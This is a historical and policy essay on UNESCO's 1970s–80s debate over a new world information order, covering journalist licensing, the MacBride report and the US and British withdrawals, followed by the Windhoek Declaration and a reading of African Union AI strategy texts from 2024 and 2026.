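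George Dalley, a State Department official, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the text no longer mentioned government control. The version UNESCO published supports his claim. It gave governments no new power over the press, and their own penal codes gave them stronger authority to close a newspaper. The last article of the UNESCO text tied all of it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1966 covenant.

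In return, Western governments accepted the word "balanced", an acknowledgement of developing countries' hopes for a new information order, and a sentence on the media's contribution to a fairer economic order. American negotiators also worked on the wording of the General Assembly's resolution of December 1978, which described the new information order as "more just and more effective". Reinhardt told the subcommittee that his side had chosen those words because they implied gradual improvement of the existing order, not a break with it.

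### How protecting journalists came to mean licensing them

The September draft removed one threat to the press but introduced another. The Secretariat listed among the draft's new elements a legal status and protection for journalists, which it thought they needed to carry out their duties under the declaration. The paragraph that called for this status and protection also required journalists to work in conformity with the declaration.

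Seán MacBride wanted journalists to have something like the protection diplomats have, and his reason was more humane. He had chaired Amnesty International and knew how often governments and armed groups jailed or killed reporters.

Critics thought special protection for journalists would lead to licensing. Someone would have to decide who is a journalist, which in practice means issuing cards or keeping a list. Whoever issues a card can also refuse or revoke it, and if the protection comes with duties, breaching them is the obvious reason to revoke it. A reporter without a card then has less protection than before, because the police can treat the missing card as proof that he is not a real journalist.

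Governments had already agreed on an identity card for journalists that was harmless because their protection did not depend on it. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions lets governments issue the card to journalists on dangerous assignments in war zones. The card only shows that its holder is a journalist. A reporter without one is still a civilian, and soldiers must not attack him.

In November 1978 the delegates removed the requirement that journalists conform to the declaration. The English text now provides only for their "protection", but the Spanish text printed in Estudios Sociales still provides for an *estatuto*, which can mean a legal status or a set of rules for a profession.

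This difference mattered in Latin America, where several countries already restricted who could work as a journalist. Costa Rica, the democracy that hosted UNESCO's regional conference in 1976, had required reporters to belong to a professional association since 1969. In 1983 its courts convicted an American reporter, Stephen Schmidt, of working without membership. The government argued that doctors and lawyers face the same kind of rule. In 1985 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected the comparison, ruling that journalism is the exercise of a freedom that belongs to everyone, so a state can't reserve it for members of an association. UNESCO had nothing to do with the Costa Rican law, which predated the dispute, but the law shows that the critics were worried about a real practice that was not confined to dictatorships.

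Critics' fears looked better founded in February 1981, when UNESCO held a meeting in Paris on the safety of journalists. A working paper by a French academic, Pierre Gaborit, proposed an international commission that would issue identity cards to journalists and could withdraw them for breaches of professional ethics. Western press organisations attacked the plan, and the meeting did not adopt it. The paper was the work of one consultant, but UNESCO had commissioned it, and it set out the steps that critics had predicted.

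### What the MacBride commission wrote

Some of the commission's members had suffered from censorship. Mochtar Lubis, an Indonesian editor, had spent years in detention under President Sukarno. The Indian member, B. G. Verghese, had lost his job as editor of the *Hindustan Times* in 1975 after criticising Indira Gandhi's government. Another member, Sergei Losev, worked for TASS.

The sharpest disagreement was between two papers that members wrote for their colleagues. Masmoudi, the Tunisian minister, wanted rules on how news is collected, processed and sent across borders, criteria for "truly objective news selection", and a right for states to have false reports corrected. He also wanted a code of ethics and rules to protect journalists from improper pressure by their employers. Dalley's summary for Congress listed further demands, including a right to restrict the flow of information across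 borders and a tribunal to monitor the media.

Elie Abel, the American member, replied that a uniform standard for journalism in the United States and the Soviet Union would be futile and dangerous. He said people who felt misrepresented could sue for libel, write to the editor or complain to a press council. He found it revealing that Masmoudi wanted to protect journalists from their employers but never mentioned protecting them from "the dead hand of government control". Abel accepted several of the practical proposals, including cheaper rates for sending news and publications, better access to satellites, and more money for training.

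The commission's interim report appeared in the summer of 1978 and alarmed Western governments because it listed ways states involved themselves in communication, such as controlling channels and limiting foreign content. Most of the list described what governments, including Canada's, were already doing. But Western delegations read the report within weeks of the September draft of the declaration and interpreted the two together.

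The 1980 final report was much harder on governments than its critics suggested. The commission wanted censorship and arbitrary control of information abolished. Where some restriction was reasonable, it had to be based in law, open to review by the courts, and consistent with international human rights instruments. The commission also wanted foreign correspondents to have access to both official and unofficial sources, including the full range of opinion within a country.

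The members refused to recommend special privileges for journalists. Like the critics, they reasoned that somebody would have to decide who was entitled to the protection, and that this would bring in the dangers of a licensing system. They argued that journalists would be safe only when everyone's human rights were protected.

Several commission members attached reservations to the report. Losev held that censorship was a matter for each country's own laws, and rejected outright the recommendation on access to unofficial sources. MacBride thought his own commission's treatment of journalists' safety was quite inadequate, and repeated that journalists should have a special status. Abel objected to passages that treated commercial media as harmful, because he thought the commission had no evidence for this.

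In his reservations, Losev, a Soviet official, objected to the passages against censorship. The most prominent supporter of a special status for journalists was a former head of Amnesty International. The two men had opposite motives, but a government that wanted to control reporters could have used either Losev's objections or the special status.

*Freedom to Suppress* (1981), published in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, attributed to the MacBride commission's report a "guided" press, controls on the international news agencies, and "especially controversial licensing" provisions. The licensing claim is wrong, since the commission considered licensing and warned against it. The claim about a guided press has slightly more basis. The commission wanted each country to have a national communication policy tied to its social, cultural and economic aims, and a ministry that includes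 newspapers in its planning will be tempted to steer them. But the commission also rejected "the universal application of preconceived models", in the words of UNESCO's *The MacBride Report 1980* (1980), and held that journalists cannot exercise responsibility without freedom.

None of this was binding. In their introduction to a journal issue on the report's twenty-fifth anniversary, De Moragas, Díez, Becerra and colleagues (2005) describe its recommendations as mainly ethical and UNESCO's endorsement as largely rhetorical.

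### What the Belgrade resolution left out

The General Conference discussed the report in Belgrade in October 1980 and agreed on its own definition of the new order instead of adopting the report's recommendations one by one. The definition's eleven considerations included press freedom, a plurality of sources and an end to the harmful effects of monopolies "public or private", which on a plain reading covers state broadcasters. It also described the freedom of journalists as inseparable from responsibility.

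William Haley, the American negotiator, objected to that last phrase because somebody might later define the responsibility precisely enough to restrict reporters. He also worried that a call for the widest possible public access to the media could let outsiders interfere in editorial decisions, and that making communication part of all development strategies could let governments use the media for any purpose. Lord Gordon-Lennox, for Britain, complained more about what was missing, asking how delegates could lay down principles that omitted freedom from censorship and access to all sources, "unofficial as well as official".

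His complaint was justified and concerned two things the MacBride commission had asked for only months earlier. Losev had dissented from both. The Belgrade resolution was therefore weaker than the commission's report, and people who treated the two as one document blamed the report for the diplomats' omissions. The West did block a Soviet draft aimed at Western news agencies, along with proposals for policing news. Western diplomats then told reporters that they would interpret the ambiguous passages liberally, which left other governments free to do the opposite.

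The conference also approved studies on how to protect journalists. The paper on identity cards came out of that work.

### The governments that backed the new order

The strongest reason to distrust the ambiguous phrases was the record of the governments that would interpret them. India is the clearest case. In June 1975 Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency. Her government cut off electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi that night, then required editors to submit political news to censors before printing it. It detained more than 200 journalists and expelled several foreign correspondents, including the *Washington Post*'s. In early 1976 it merged the country's four news agencies into one, called Samachar, and passed a law against publishing "objectionable matter", including anything likely to bring the government into hatred or contempt.

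All of this was in force when non-aligned ministers met in New Delhi in July 1976 to set up their pool of press agencies and declare that people have a right to accurate information. Mrs Gandhi, who opened the meeting, wanted Africans to report on Africa and others to have access to an Indian explanation of events in India. But the censor blocked Indian editors whose explanations differed from hers. Samachar was the kind of strong national agency that the new order called for, and it was also part of the censorship system.

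India was not alone. Masmoudi represented a one-party state. McPhail collected press reports that Tanzania kept foreign journalists out of a summit of African leaders in October 1978, during the Paris conference, and that Iraqi police excluded a *Guardian* correspondent from a meeting in Baghdad the following week. In November, within days of Idi Amin's army occupying a strip of Tanzania, a Ugandan delegate told the conference that a hostile press was spreading "deliberate untruths" about his country. During the Belgrade conference, Zambia arrested a French news agency's correspondent for reporting a threatened coup, a report that Lunghi says proved accurate. He adds that the governments with a near-monopoly over news at home complained most loudly about the West's monopoly abroad.

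Abel pointed out that in most developing countries newspapers could not subscribe directly to a foreign news agency. The subscriber was the government or an agency it controlled, so officials could already filter incoming news. But they could not control what Reuters or Associated Press told the rest of the world about them, which helps to explain why state responsibility for international reporting appealed to these governments. Article XII would have let them complain to someone who could be held responsible.

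The new order's supporters varied. Jamaica's prime minister, Michael Manley, was a leading advocate, and his government took over a private radio station. But the island's two private newspapers kept attacking him, and he lost the October 1980 election. Costa Rica had free elections but an unusually restrictive rule on who could be a reporter.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the new order answered that critics had focused on a few phrases and ignored most of the programme, which concerned equipment, training, and the cost of sending news. The adopted texts support them. The only specific help that the 1978 declaration requires from states is help for media in developing countries to obtain resources and cooperate with others. The MacBride commission devoted much of its report to the price of newsprint, the allocation of radio frequencies, and telecommunications charges. Hart had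 made a similar argument at the Paris conference. She thought international agreements to protect journalists mattered less than the fact that those in poor countries often lacked the minimum facilities for their work.

They could also point out that no UNESCO text caused the censorship. India's emergency began more than a year before the Nairobi conference and rested on India's own constitution and laws. Governments did not need a UNESCO declaration to jail reporters, and the 1978 declaration called on them to guarantee reporters' freedom.

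These replies are convincing for the declaration as adopted and for the MacBride report, but weak for the Nairobi draft, which would have done much of what its critics feared. They also leave out that the texts improved because Western governments and press organisations objected loudly for years, which got the sentences on state responsibility removed. Critics who had been right in 1976 were still making the same charge in 1981 against the MacBride report, which agreed with them about licensing.

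Supporters could have reduced much of the suspicion by holding themselves to the standards they set for the news agencies. The Dutch scholar Cees Hamelink, who sympathised with the new order, criticised the MacBride report for avoiding the lack of democracy in some of the countries that campaigned for the new order. Armand Mattelart, a Belgian scholar whom De Moragas and colleagues cite, said more bluntly that some governments supported it to hide their own violations of free expression.

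India later showed that a country could want more balanced news without wanting censorship. Voters removed Mrs Gandhi in March 1977. The new government ended the censorship, repealed the law on objectionable matter and broke Samachar up into the four agencies it had replaced, but it kept India in the non-aligned news pool.

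## Why the UNESCO effort stalled

The United States joined the consensus in Belgrade in October 1980, when UNESCO's members defined the new order. In December 1983 it gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, and in 1989 the remaining members dropped the subject. The language had not become more threatening before the American notice. By 1983 the members were calling the new order "an evolving and continuous process". According to Cabedoche (2011), in *Le rapport McBride, conférence du consensus avant l'heure*, UNESCO adopted this wording to dissuade the Americans from leaving. The disputed phrases had already done damage, but they do not explain the timing of the break.

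### The press campaign

American publishers set up the World Press Freedom Committee in 1976, before most of the disputed texts existed. According to Nordenstreng, its first success came that July at a conference in San José, where it made the idea of national communication policies so controversial that UNESCO's work on them lost momentum. Roger Heacock, who studied the press coverage, concluded in 1977 that press associations and news agencies had campaigned systematically against the conference.

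Besides lobbying, the committee published training manuals for African journalists in English and French, and it supplied legal arguments in the Costa Rican case in which the Inter-American Court ruled against compulsory membership.

Its best-known achievement was a meeting in May 1981 at Talloires, a French village where its partner, Tufts University, has a campus. Cabedoche counts 21 delegations of media representatives, most of them Western, including the heads of the world news agencies. In the Talloires Declaration they asked UNESCO to stop trying to regulate news content or write rules for the press. They opposed licensing, any international code of ethics and, like the MacBride commission, special protection for journalists. They promised help with training and equipment in poorer countries. M'Bow (1981), in *Address by Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, Director-General of UNESCO*, assured the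 same meeting that UNESCO attached great importance to the free flow of information. The *New York Times* applauded the outcome and TASS denounced it.

The declaration was hard to argue with because it accepted much of the practical case for balanced flow and rejected only the rules. Its weakness was that the help was voluntary. In 1982 the United States gave $100,000 to UNESCO's new aid programme for communication, a third of what the Soviet Union gave.

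Congress passed a law in 1982 to stop American payments if UNESCO took steps to license journalists, censor news or impose a compulsory code. The State Department reported in February 1983 that UNESCO was doing none of these things. Ten months later, the government still gave notice that it would withdraw from UNESCO.

American newspapers were a party to the dispute they were reporting on, because they jointly owned the Associated Press. The National News Council, which examined complaints about the American press, studied newspaper coverage of the Belgrade conference. It found 173 news and feature stories on the communications debate and none on UNESCO's work in literacy, energy or historic monuments, though the conference lasted six weeks. Even if the stories were accurate, a reader who relied on them would have thought that UNESCO did little except argue about the press.

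When the United States gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* reported that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, liberal papers that seldom praised the Reagan administration, applauded the decision. The campaign had made leaving respectable but had not created popular demand for it. Cabedoche describes a reluctant public that the government had to win over.

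### The withdrawals of 1984 and 1985

On 28 December 1983 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, told M'Bow in a letter, printed in Spanish as *Retiro de Estados Unidos de la UNESCO* (1983), that the United States would leave at the end of 1984. He complained that UNESCO now served the political purposes of member states instead of its international mission. *United States informs UNESCO of intent to withdraw*, a report of the announcement, quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that UNESCO had "extraneously politicized virtually every subject it deals with" and was hostile to the free market and the free press.

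The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, listed four official reasons for the US decision to leave UNESCO in *Improvements Needed In UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, And Budgeting Practices* (1984). The US said UNESCO had taken up political issues outside its constitution, brought "statist" ideas into its programmes that stressed the rights of states over those of individuals, let its budget grow without restraint, and managed its staff, programmes and money badly. Only the complaint about statist ideas clearly covers the new information order, and it covers other things too.

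Britain gave notice in December 1984 that it would leave UNESCO, and left a year later. Timothy Raison, the minister for overseas development, told the Commons that UNESCO's work had been "harmfully politicised" and its management inefficient (Hansard, 1985). Singapore left at the same time, mainly because of the cost.

The United States contributed 86.2 million dollars, or 25 per cent, of UNESCO's regular budget for 1984–85, and Britain contributed about 5 per cent. UNESCO therefore lost roughly 30 per cent of its regular budget when the two countries withdrew. Member states' dues funded that budget, which made up 62 per cent of UNESCO's total funds. The rest came from other UN agencies and voluntary contributions, so the loss was about a fifth of the total.

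The United States also left halfway through UNESCO's two-year budget, and the two sides disagreed about whether it owed its contribution for the second year. Official papers collected in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* show that all but one of the jurists M'Bow consulted thought it did. Shultz had anticipated such claims by asserting that UNESCO owed the United States money.

### How well the official reasons stand up

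The charge of bad management was sound. The GAO found that M'Bow personally approved every staff contract extension, between 480 and 600 a year, and had left the post of deputy director-general empty for nearly three years. UNESCO had no effective way to tell whether its programmes worked. A working group appointed by M'Bow found duplicated activities in 57 of 186 subprogrammes. The duplicated work cost 11.5 million dollars, about 3 per cent of the regular budget, which was wasteful but hardly a scandal. The external auditors had certified the accounts as accurate.

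The charge about spending is weaker. M'Bow replied to Shultz that the new budget was 56 million dollars smaller than the last one, the largest cut, he believed, that any UN body had ever made. But UNESCO paid many of its bills in French francs, and the dollar had risen so far against the franc that fewer dollars bought more. A later audit, GAO's *UNESCO Status of Improvements in Management, Personnel, Financial, and Budgeting Practices* (1992), removed the effect of exchange rates and inflation:

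| Budget period | Real growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1977–78 | 7.5% |
| 1979–80 | −1.0% |
| 1981–83 | 1.0% |
| 1984–85 | 7.9% |
| 1986–87 | −14.3% |
| 1988–89 | −2.2% |

The Americans were right about budget growth for 1984–85, in a budget the General Conference had approved a month before they gave notice of withdrawal. The budget had hardly grown in the previous five years. It then fell by more than a quarter over the two years 1986–87.

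The complaint that UNESCO was politicised was partly true and very old. In 1974 UNESCO had voted to withhold funds from Israel and keep it out of its European group, and the Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO ponders a future without US; other nations seek reform from within* recalls that President Ford responded by holding back the American contribution for two years. But Poland had walked out in 1952, accusing UNESCO of having become "a docile instrument of the cold war" for the West, and South Africa left because of UNESCO's publications about race. M'Bow also reminded Shultz that the United States had helped make the organisation more political. In 1954 the United States was among the governments that turned Executive Board members from independent intellectuals into representatives of their states.

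### A different government in Washington

Nordenstreng thinks the withdrawals had little to do with the new information order. He attributes them to a turn away from international organisations that began when Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. He quotes a former Carter administration official who called UNESCO "the Grenada of the United Nations", after the small Caribbean island that American troops invaded in 1983. The comparison presents UNESCO as a target small enough to attack easily, as a warning to larger ones.

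The American record before 1981 supports him. In 1977 a staff report to the Senate's foreign relations committee predicted that there would be a new information order "whether we like it or not" and advised the United States to help shape it. At the 1978 General Conference John Reinhardt offered American help with training centres and satellite links for rural areas. The disputed demands were the same then and the texts were worse, but the government bargained. After 1981 the United States also refused to sign the new treaty on the law of the sea, and in 1985 Congress voted to cut US dues to the UN unless the big contributors got more say over the budget.

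Shultz's letter also supports him. Shultz accepted that the 1983 General Conference had gone fairly well and thanked M'Bow for his part in it, but argued that if this was the best UNESCO could do, there was little hope of a real return to its founding principles. If the United States had wanted changes in a text, it would have treated a better conference as a reason to wait.

The United States stayed in the other UN agencies when it left UNESCO, and Shultz assured the UN secretary-general that he planned no wider retreat. It had also left the International Labour Organisation in 1977 to force reform, and returned in 1980. Calling the UNESCO withdrawal "a turn from multilateralism" therefore slightly overstates it. The administration disliked being outvoted in bodies it paid for, and UNESCO was the one it could most easily do without.

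On the commercial version of this argument, Washington was protecting its media and telecommunications companies. These companies did have interests to protect. The agencies at Talloires sold news, and American firms stood to gain from the deregulation of telecommunications then under way. Cabedoche thinks this deregulation made the new order look to Reagan like a nationalisation of the media. But evidence that companies pressed for the exit itself is missing. Edmund Hennelly, who headed the American delegation in 1983, was an oil company executive, and M'Bow praised him for making compromise possible.

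### How much the censorship charge explains

In a 1984 memorandum printed with Shultz's letter, William Harley, the State Department's communications consultant, wrote that discontent over communications was not the main reason the United States was leaving UNESCO. It was, however, one of the greatest concerns and had received the most publicity. Harley still described the new order as a way for governments to define "responsible" journalism and control what reporters wrote about them.

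Those who cared most about press freedom did not think the charge justified leaving. Freedom House (1983), an American group that monitors political liberty and had criticised UNESCO for years, urged Reagan to stay. Its director, Leonard Sussman, wanted the United States to fight from inside. Kroeger, in *UNESCO pullout intent is reform*, reports his view that fifteen years of American apathy had "helped produce some of the very flaws we now loudly attack". He added that a year after giving notice, the government had still not given even its closest allies a specific list of grievances. France, West Germany and Canada had opposed the same drafts as the United States, but all three stayed.

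Later events also suggest that the new order was not the only reason the United States left. UNESCO dropped it in 1989, but the United States did not return then. In a 1990 review, the State Department found UNESCO's management reform particularly disappointing. The United States announced its return only in 2002, five years after Britain had rejoined, and has since given notice to leave twice more.

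The charge had already narrowed the programme by 1978. It also left UNESCO with few defenders among Western journalists, who might otherwise have objected when their governments withdrew. The conduct of governments such as Indira Gandhi's contributed as much to this as the press associations did.

### Allies who wanted different things

Soviet support brought the developing countries votes but damaged their credibility. Soviet officials regarded Western broadcasters as a Trojan horse, and the media declaration had begun as their proposal, so American officials could present the whole programme as Soviet policy. When Time asked Jean Gerard, the American ambassador to UNESCO, about the lost money, she replied that UNESCO's worst programmes resembled Soviet policy, so the Soviets should "pay for them". Presenting it that way was unfair to the non-aligned countries, whose complaints about the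 news agencies were their own, and to the MacBride report, which the socialist countries dismissed as pro-Western.

The alliance also depended on Moscow's continued interest. Armand Mattelart accused the Soviet Union of using Third World demands to keep its own communication system closed. Once Mikhail Gorbachev began to relax that system in the late 1980s, his diplomats had no reason to defend the old position and abandoned it at UNESCO.

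Developing countries also disagreed among themselves, mostly about causes and remedies. Cabedoche had collected their views in the 1970s for a book that the MacBride commission drew on. Laurent Dona-Fologo, the Ivory Coast's information minister, hoped mainly for a transfer of technology. Masmoudi insisted that he wanted only the free flow of information. Sylvain Bemba, from Congo, thought a new information order would be an illusion until there was a new economic order. Bara Diouf, who ran the Senegalese daily *Le Soleil*, wanted to apply the information order according to each country's "maturity for democracy". The journalist Ibrahim Signaté argued that African media would have to earn their competitiveness, because nobody could decree it.

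Such a coalition can agree on a grievance much more easily than on what to ask for, which helps to explain why the Belgrade definition was a list of considerations on which the order "could" rest. Everyone could sign the list, but it was too vague to carry out. Betty Zimmerman, the Canadian member of the MacBride commission, later said that she and her colleagues had "missed the boat". Nordenstreng, who supported the new order throughout, admits that the concept stayed shallow, and that a poorly worked-out idea is easy to suppress once its political backers weaken. He still thinks the order fell more because of power than because of argument. The two explanations are compatible, because a vaguer programme needs stronger backers.

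### Money, satellites and the missing treaty

Economic trouble also weakened the effort's backers. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign debts, and dozens of developing countries soon needed rescue loans, which came with demands to cut public spending. Oil prices were falling, which removed the bargaining power that had made the 1970s campaign possible.

The debt crisis probably affected votes at UNESCO less than one might expect. M'Bow told Shultz that in November 1983, more than a year after Mexico announced it could not meet its debt payments, over two thirds of the members were ready to approve a bigger budget than the one they adopted. They accepted a lower figure, which M'Bow based on a Nordic proposal, for the sake of consensus. Debtor governments were still willing to outvote their largest creditor, but they had lost the money to build news agencies and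 transmitters themselves, and so the chance to pursue balanced flow without UNESCO.

The New International Economic Order, which had the same sponsors, stalled at about the same time. At a summit in Cancún in October 1981 the rich countries agreed to nothing definite, and the global negotiations that the developing countries wanted never began. Nobody had accused the economic programme of censorship, and no press committee had campaigned against it. This suggests that the information order would have struggled in the 1980s even if its texts had been faultless.

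Technology worked against the sovereignty claim in particular. Supporters of prior consent won their biggest vote in December 1982, when the UN General Assembly adopted principles on direct satellite television by 107 votes to 13. A state planning such a service was to consult the receiving countries and reach agreements with them first. Most Western countries opposed the resolution or abstained, and it was not binding. In 1991 a company in Hong Kong began beaming channels across Asia, and cable operators in India sold them to households without waiting for their government to agree. The claim failed even in the text of the principles on satellite surveys of the earth, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1986. They gave a surveyed country access to data about its territory on reasonable terms, but no right to refuse the survey.

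The one rule with legal force came from a technical body, the International Telecommunication Union, which allocates radio frequencies. Its regulations required operators of broadcasting satellites to limit signal spillover into other countries unless those countries had agreed to it. In 1977 it also adopted a plan that gave each country in Europe, Africa and Asia its own satellite channels. Western governments accepted the rule because it dealt with interference and did not mention content. Broadcasters later avoided it by using telecommunications satellites, which the plan did not cover.

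The new order lacked a binding treaty mostly because of the weakness that the other explanations describe. Governments that could not get the United States to pay for a training centre were not going to get it to ratify a convention on the duties of the press. Treaties do last longer than declarations. UNESCO's lawyers concluded in 1985 that the United States remained a party to the World Heritage Convention and the copyright conventions after it left UNESCO, whereas its exit ended any part it had in the new order. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The UN already had a treaty about false news, the Convention on the International Right of Correction, which came into force in 1962. Under it, a government that objected to a foreign report could send its own version to the state where the report had appeared. That state had to pass the version on to the press, which was free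 to ignore it. Of the four countries with large news agencies, only France joined, and governments hardly used the convention.

The change in Washington best explains the withdrawals, and the loss of bargaining power best explains why the remaining members did not carry on without the Americans. The censorship charge had its effect earlier, by shaping what the programme could contain.

### The strategy of 1989

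M'Bow did not win a third term. Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist, succeeded him in November 1987, and the same General Conference approved a programme that still mentioned the new order, though the mention was gone two years later. According to Cabedoche, who relies on the UNESCO official Alain Modoux, the Executive Board had prepared a text that kept the phrase about an evolving and continuous process, and Mayor submitted his own. The General Conference gave both texts to a small group under a Swiss chairman, and the members quickly adopted the group's version.

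UNESCO's new communication strategy aimed to encourage the free flow of information within countries as well as between them, help developing countries build up their means of communication, and promote a wider and better balanced dissemination of information "without any obstacle to freedom of expression". The Japanese delegate supplied the quoted words to reassure members who thought the wording before them sounded like the old programme. The central phrase of the 1978 declaration therefore survived, but with a condition that ruled out prior consent and state control.

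Modoux insists that the new order disappeared by the unanimous will of the member states and not through an Anglo-Saxon plot. He helped to run the new policy, and the unanimity should be treated with some caution, since UNESCO had lost more than a quarter of its budget and its members hoped to get the Americans back. In Britain, the parliamentary motion *United Kingdom And Unesco* (Wells, 1990) congratulated Mayor on settling the issue of press freedom, among other things. Still, the developing countries had the votes to keep the phrase and chose not to use them. At the UN in New York they went on voting for a yearly resolution that mentioned it, which risked nothing. Academics and journalists' organisations took up the cause at annual meetings named after MacBride, first held in Harare in 1989.

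### The Windhoek Declaration

In February 1990, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall fell, Mayor invited independent journalists from the Soviet bloc to a meeting with Western colleagues. African diplomats who attended as observers asked him for a similar meeting in Africa. Their request led to a seminar for newspaper journalists in Windhoek, the capital of newly independent Namibia, from 29 April to 3 May 1991.

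The participants defined an independent press as one free from government, political or economic control, and from control over the materials and equipment that newspapers need. They defined a pluralistic press as one without monopolies "of any kind" and with as many newspapers as possible reflecting the opinions of the community. They described one-party states that controlled all information, licensing systems that limited who could publish, and restrictions on newsprint and reporters' travel. They counted at least 17 journalists, editors or publishers in African prisons, and 48 African journalists killed because of their work between 1969 and 1990.

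*The Windhoek Declaration*, as published by MISA, the press freedom organisation that grew out of the seminar, also sought funding. It asked the international community to support a list of practical projects and to find out what funds existed, on what conditions and how newspapers could apply. The projects included research into duties and quotas on newsprint and printing equipment. The declaration asked foreign donors to fund state media only where the authorities guaranteed freedom of expression.

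In the 1970s and 1980s, supporters of the new order often described the censorship charge as a Western pretext. African journalists later made the same charge against their own governments, and their complaints included licensing. But they did not adopt the whole Western position. They treated the price of paper and the ownership of printing presses as press freedom questions, as developing countries had for fifteen years, while Western publishers had usually left these matters to aid budgets. They still demanded balance but rejected the claim that a government could demand it on their behalf.

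The seminar is limited evidence, because UNESCO and the UN organised it after UNESCO had changed its own policy. The text in UNESCO's *Declarations on Promoting Independent and Pluralistic Media* (1991) opens by citing the 1989 resolution. The participants worked for newspapers, many of them private or independent, which stood to gain from the proposals. They did not speak for state broadcasters, which reached far more Africans. Yet the journalists had experienced what the argument was about, and the repression they listed shows how little the governments that spoke for African information in Paris represented the Africans who produced it.

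African diplomats then sponsored the journalists' text at UNESCO, whose member states approved it unchanged, although it criticised some of them. In 1992 UNESCO opened its communication aid to private media on the same terms as state media. Seminars in Kazakhstan, Chile, Yemen and Bulgaria produced similar declarations, and in 1993 the UN made 3 May World Press Freedom Day. Nordenstreng reads these declarations as proof that the issues of the new order remained alive. The declarations did keep its concerns about supply and ownership, but they reversed its position on the role of the state.

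### The World Summit on the Information Society

Some of the old themes returned at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN and the International Telecommunication Union held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments talked about a "digital divide" between people with and without the internet. They agreed on general aims such as universal access, cultural diversity and the use of many languages online, and reaffirmed Article 19. Cabedoche notes that the governments avoided harder questions that the MacBride commission had at least raised, such as the balance between public and commercial interests.

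The sharpest dispute concerned the internet's system of names and addresses, which a Californian organisation managed under contract to the American government. Many developing countries wanted an intergovernmental body to take it over. Instead they got the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly discussion that was open to companies and citizens' groups but had no power to make decisions. The final Tunis text described policy authority over public issues on the internet as "the sovereign right of States". This was a plainer statement of information sovereignty than UNESCO's members had agreed on in 1980, but it was no more binding. Tunisia's government, which Masmoudi had once served as information minister, was censoring websites at the time, and its police harassed local journalists and activists while the delegates met.

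## What the African Union has asked for on AI

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, began work on AI in 2019. Its communications ministers met that year in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked for a working group to study a common African stance. People who speak of African demands on AI now mostly mean two later texts, a strategy from July 2024 and a communiqué from April 2026. Neither proposes banning foreign AI models or content made with them. Like the UNESCO texts, both contain phrases that a government could stretch, and commentators have already paraphrased some of these phrases loosely.

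### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has more than sixty pages, most of them on farming, health, schools, skills and start-ups. The Executive Council, made up of member states' foreign ministers, adopted it in Accra. UNESCO gave technical support, and the chapter on information draws heavily on a UNESCO policy brief about generative AI. The strategy covers some of the same problems as the new information order, which UNESCO dropped in 1989.

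The passage closest to the old complaint about news agencies is in a chapter on gender equality and inclusion. The drafters wrote that generative models in English show "a kind of domination of advanced countries' worldviews" and threaten African cultures and languages. They cited no study, though the survey experiments on OpenAI's models give the claim some support. They recommended investing in software that handles African languages, helping to digitise languages that have few texts online, and using AI to preserve cultural heritage. No recommendation in the chapter restricts a model for being English or foreign.

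A second, broader passage, in a list of risks to African values, warns that "external influence" from AI developed outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, Pan-African values and civil liberties. The same entry mentions election manipulation and unlawful surveillance of citizens, which a country's own government can carry out as easily as a foreign company can.

In the chapter on what the African Union calls information integrity, the drafters worried about "illegal and harmful content" and about AI that spreads misinformation, disinformation and hate speech. They thought these damage social cohesion, democracy and "the right to access accurate information". Their main answer was media and information literacy, the skills to find, check and judge information. All four actions proposed in the chapter concern literacy. The AU would finish a regional framework that UNESCO is helping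 to prepare, train officials, hold an annual awareness week, and run campaigns so that people do not unknowingly pass on false generated content. Literacy lets readers judge accuracy for themselves, so it avoids the problem that critics found in the New Delhi Declaration of 1976.

One recommendation in the chapter does call for a legal framework to regulate digital platforms and protect Africans from misuse of new technologies. It doesn't specify whether this would be a continental or a national law, who would enforce it, or whether it would cover users' posts or only how companies run their services. A law that made platforms explain how they rank posts would fit the recommendation, but so would one that let a minister order deletions. Eighteen pages earlier, the AU wanted rules on social media, "content generators" and distributors to follow international standards, a limit that a ministry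 would leave out if it quoted only the recommendation.

Two other proposals involve approval before use, which makes them look a little like prior consent. Under the first, states would check AI systems before schools adopt them. This is ordinary purchasing, like choosing textbooks, and pupils could still use a rejected product at home. Under the second, a regional AI Ethics Board would review applications from research groups that want to build large new systems likely to affect African societies. The AU did not say whether the board could refuse an application, or whether a company in California would have to apply. If such companies did not have to apply, the board would mainly slow down African laboratories, which the rest of the Strategy is meant to help.

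The Strategy comes closest to the phrase "AI sovereignty" in its short chapter on money, where the AU wanted AI development to depend primarily on African governments and companies "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". It admitted in the same paragraph that African private finance for AI was insignificant. In other chapters, the AU sought money and technical help from development agencies, philanthropists and global companies, including companies that profit from data African users generate. Supporters of the new information order had the same difficulty when they adopted self-reliance as a principle and then asked Western governments to pay for training centres.

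### The communiqué of 16 April 2026

The Peace and Security Council is the AU body that deals with wars and coups, and it has fifteen member states at a time. In April 2026 their ministers met in Addis Ababa under Ethiopia's chairmanship and adopted the Council's *Communiqué* (2026).

Paragraph 5, a single sentence, emphasises the need for Africa "to shape and control its AI technology" and to ensure its AI sovereignty "in the entire AI ecosystem". The ministers defined neither phrase. "Its AI technology" could mean the systems that Africans build or all the systems they use, and two research organisations that follow the Council have paraphrased it differently. Amani Africa's *Monthly Digest on the AUPSC* (2026) narrows the claim to Africa controlling "its own AI technologies", while the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty*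 widens it to Africa asserting "sovereignty over AI". On the narrow reading, paragraph 5 expresses a wish for an African AI industry, while on the wide reading it claims the right to decide how foreign systems operate in Africa, which is information sovereignty.

The narrow reading fits the rest of the communiqué better, since in the neighbouring paragraphs the African Union asks for AI in African languages, more investment, a research centre, and a larger African role in writing global rules. Still, a ministry that prefers the wide reading can point to the words "control" and "entire".

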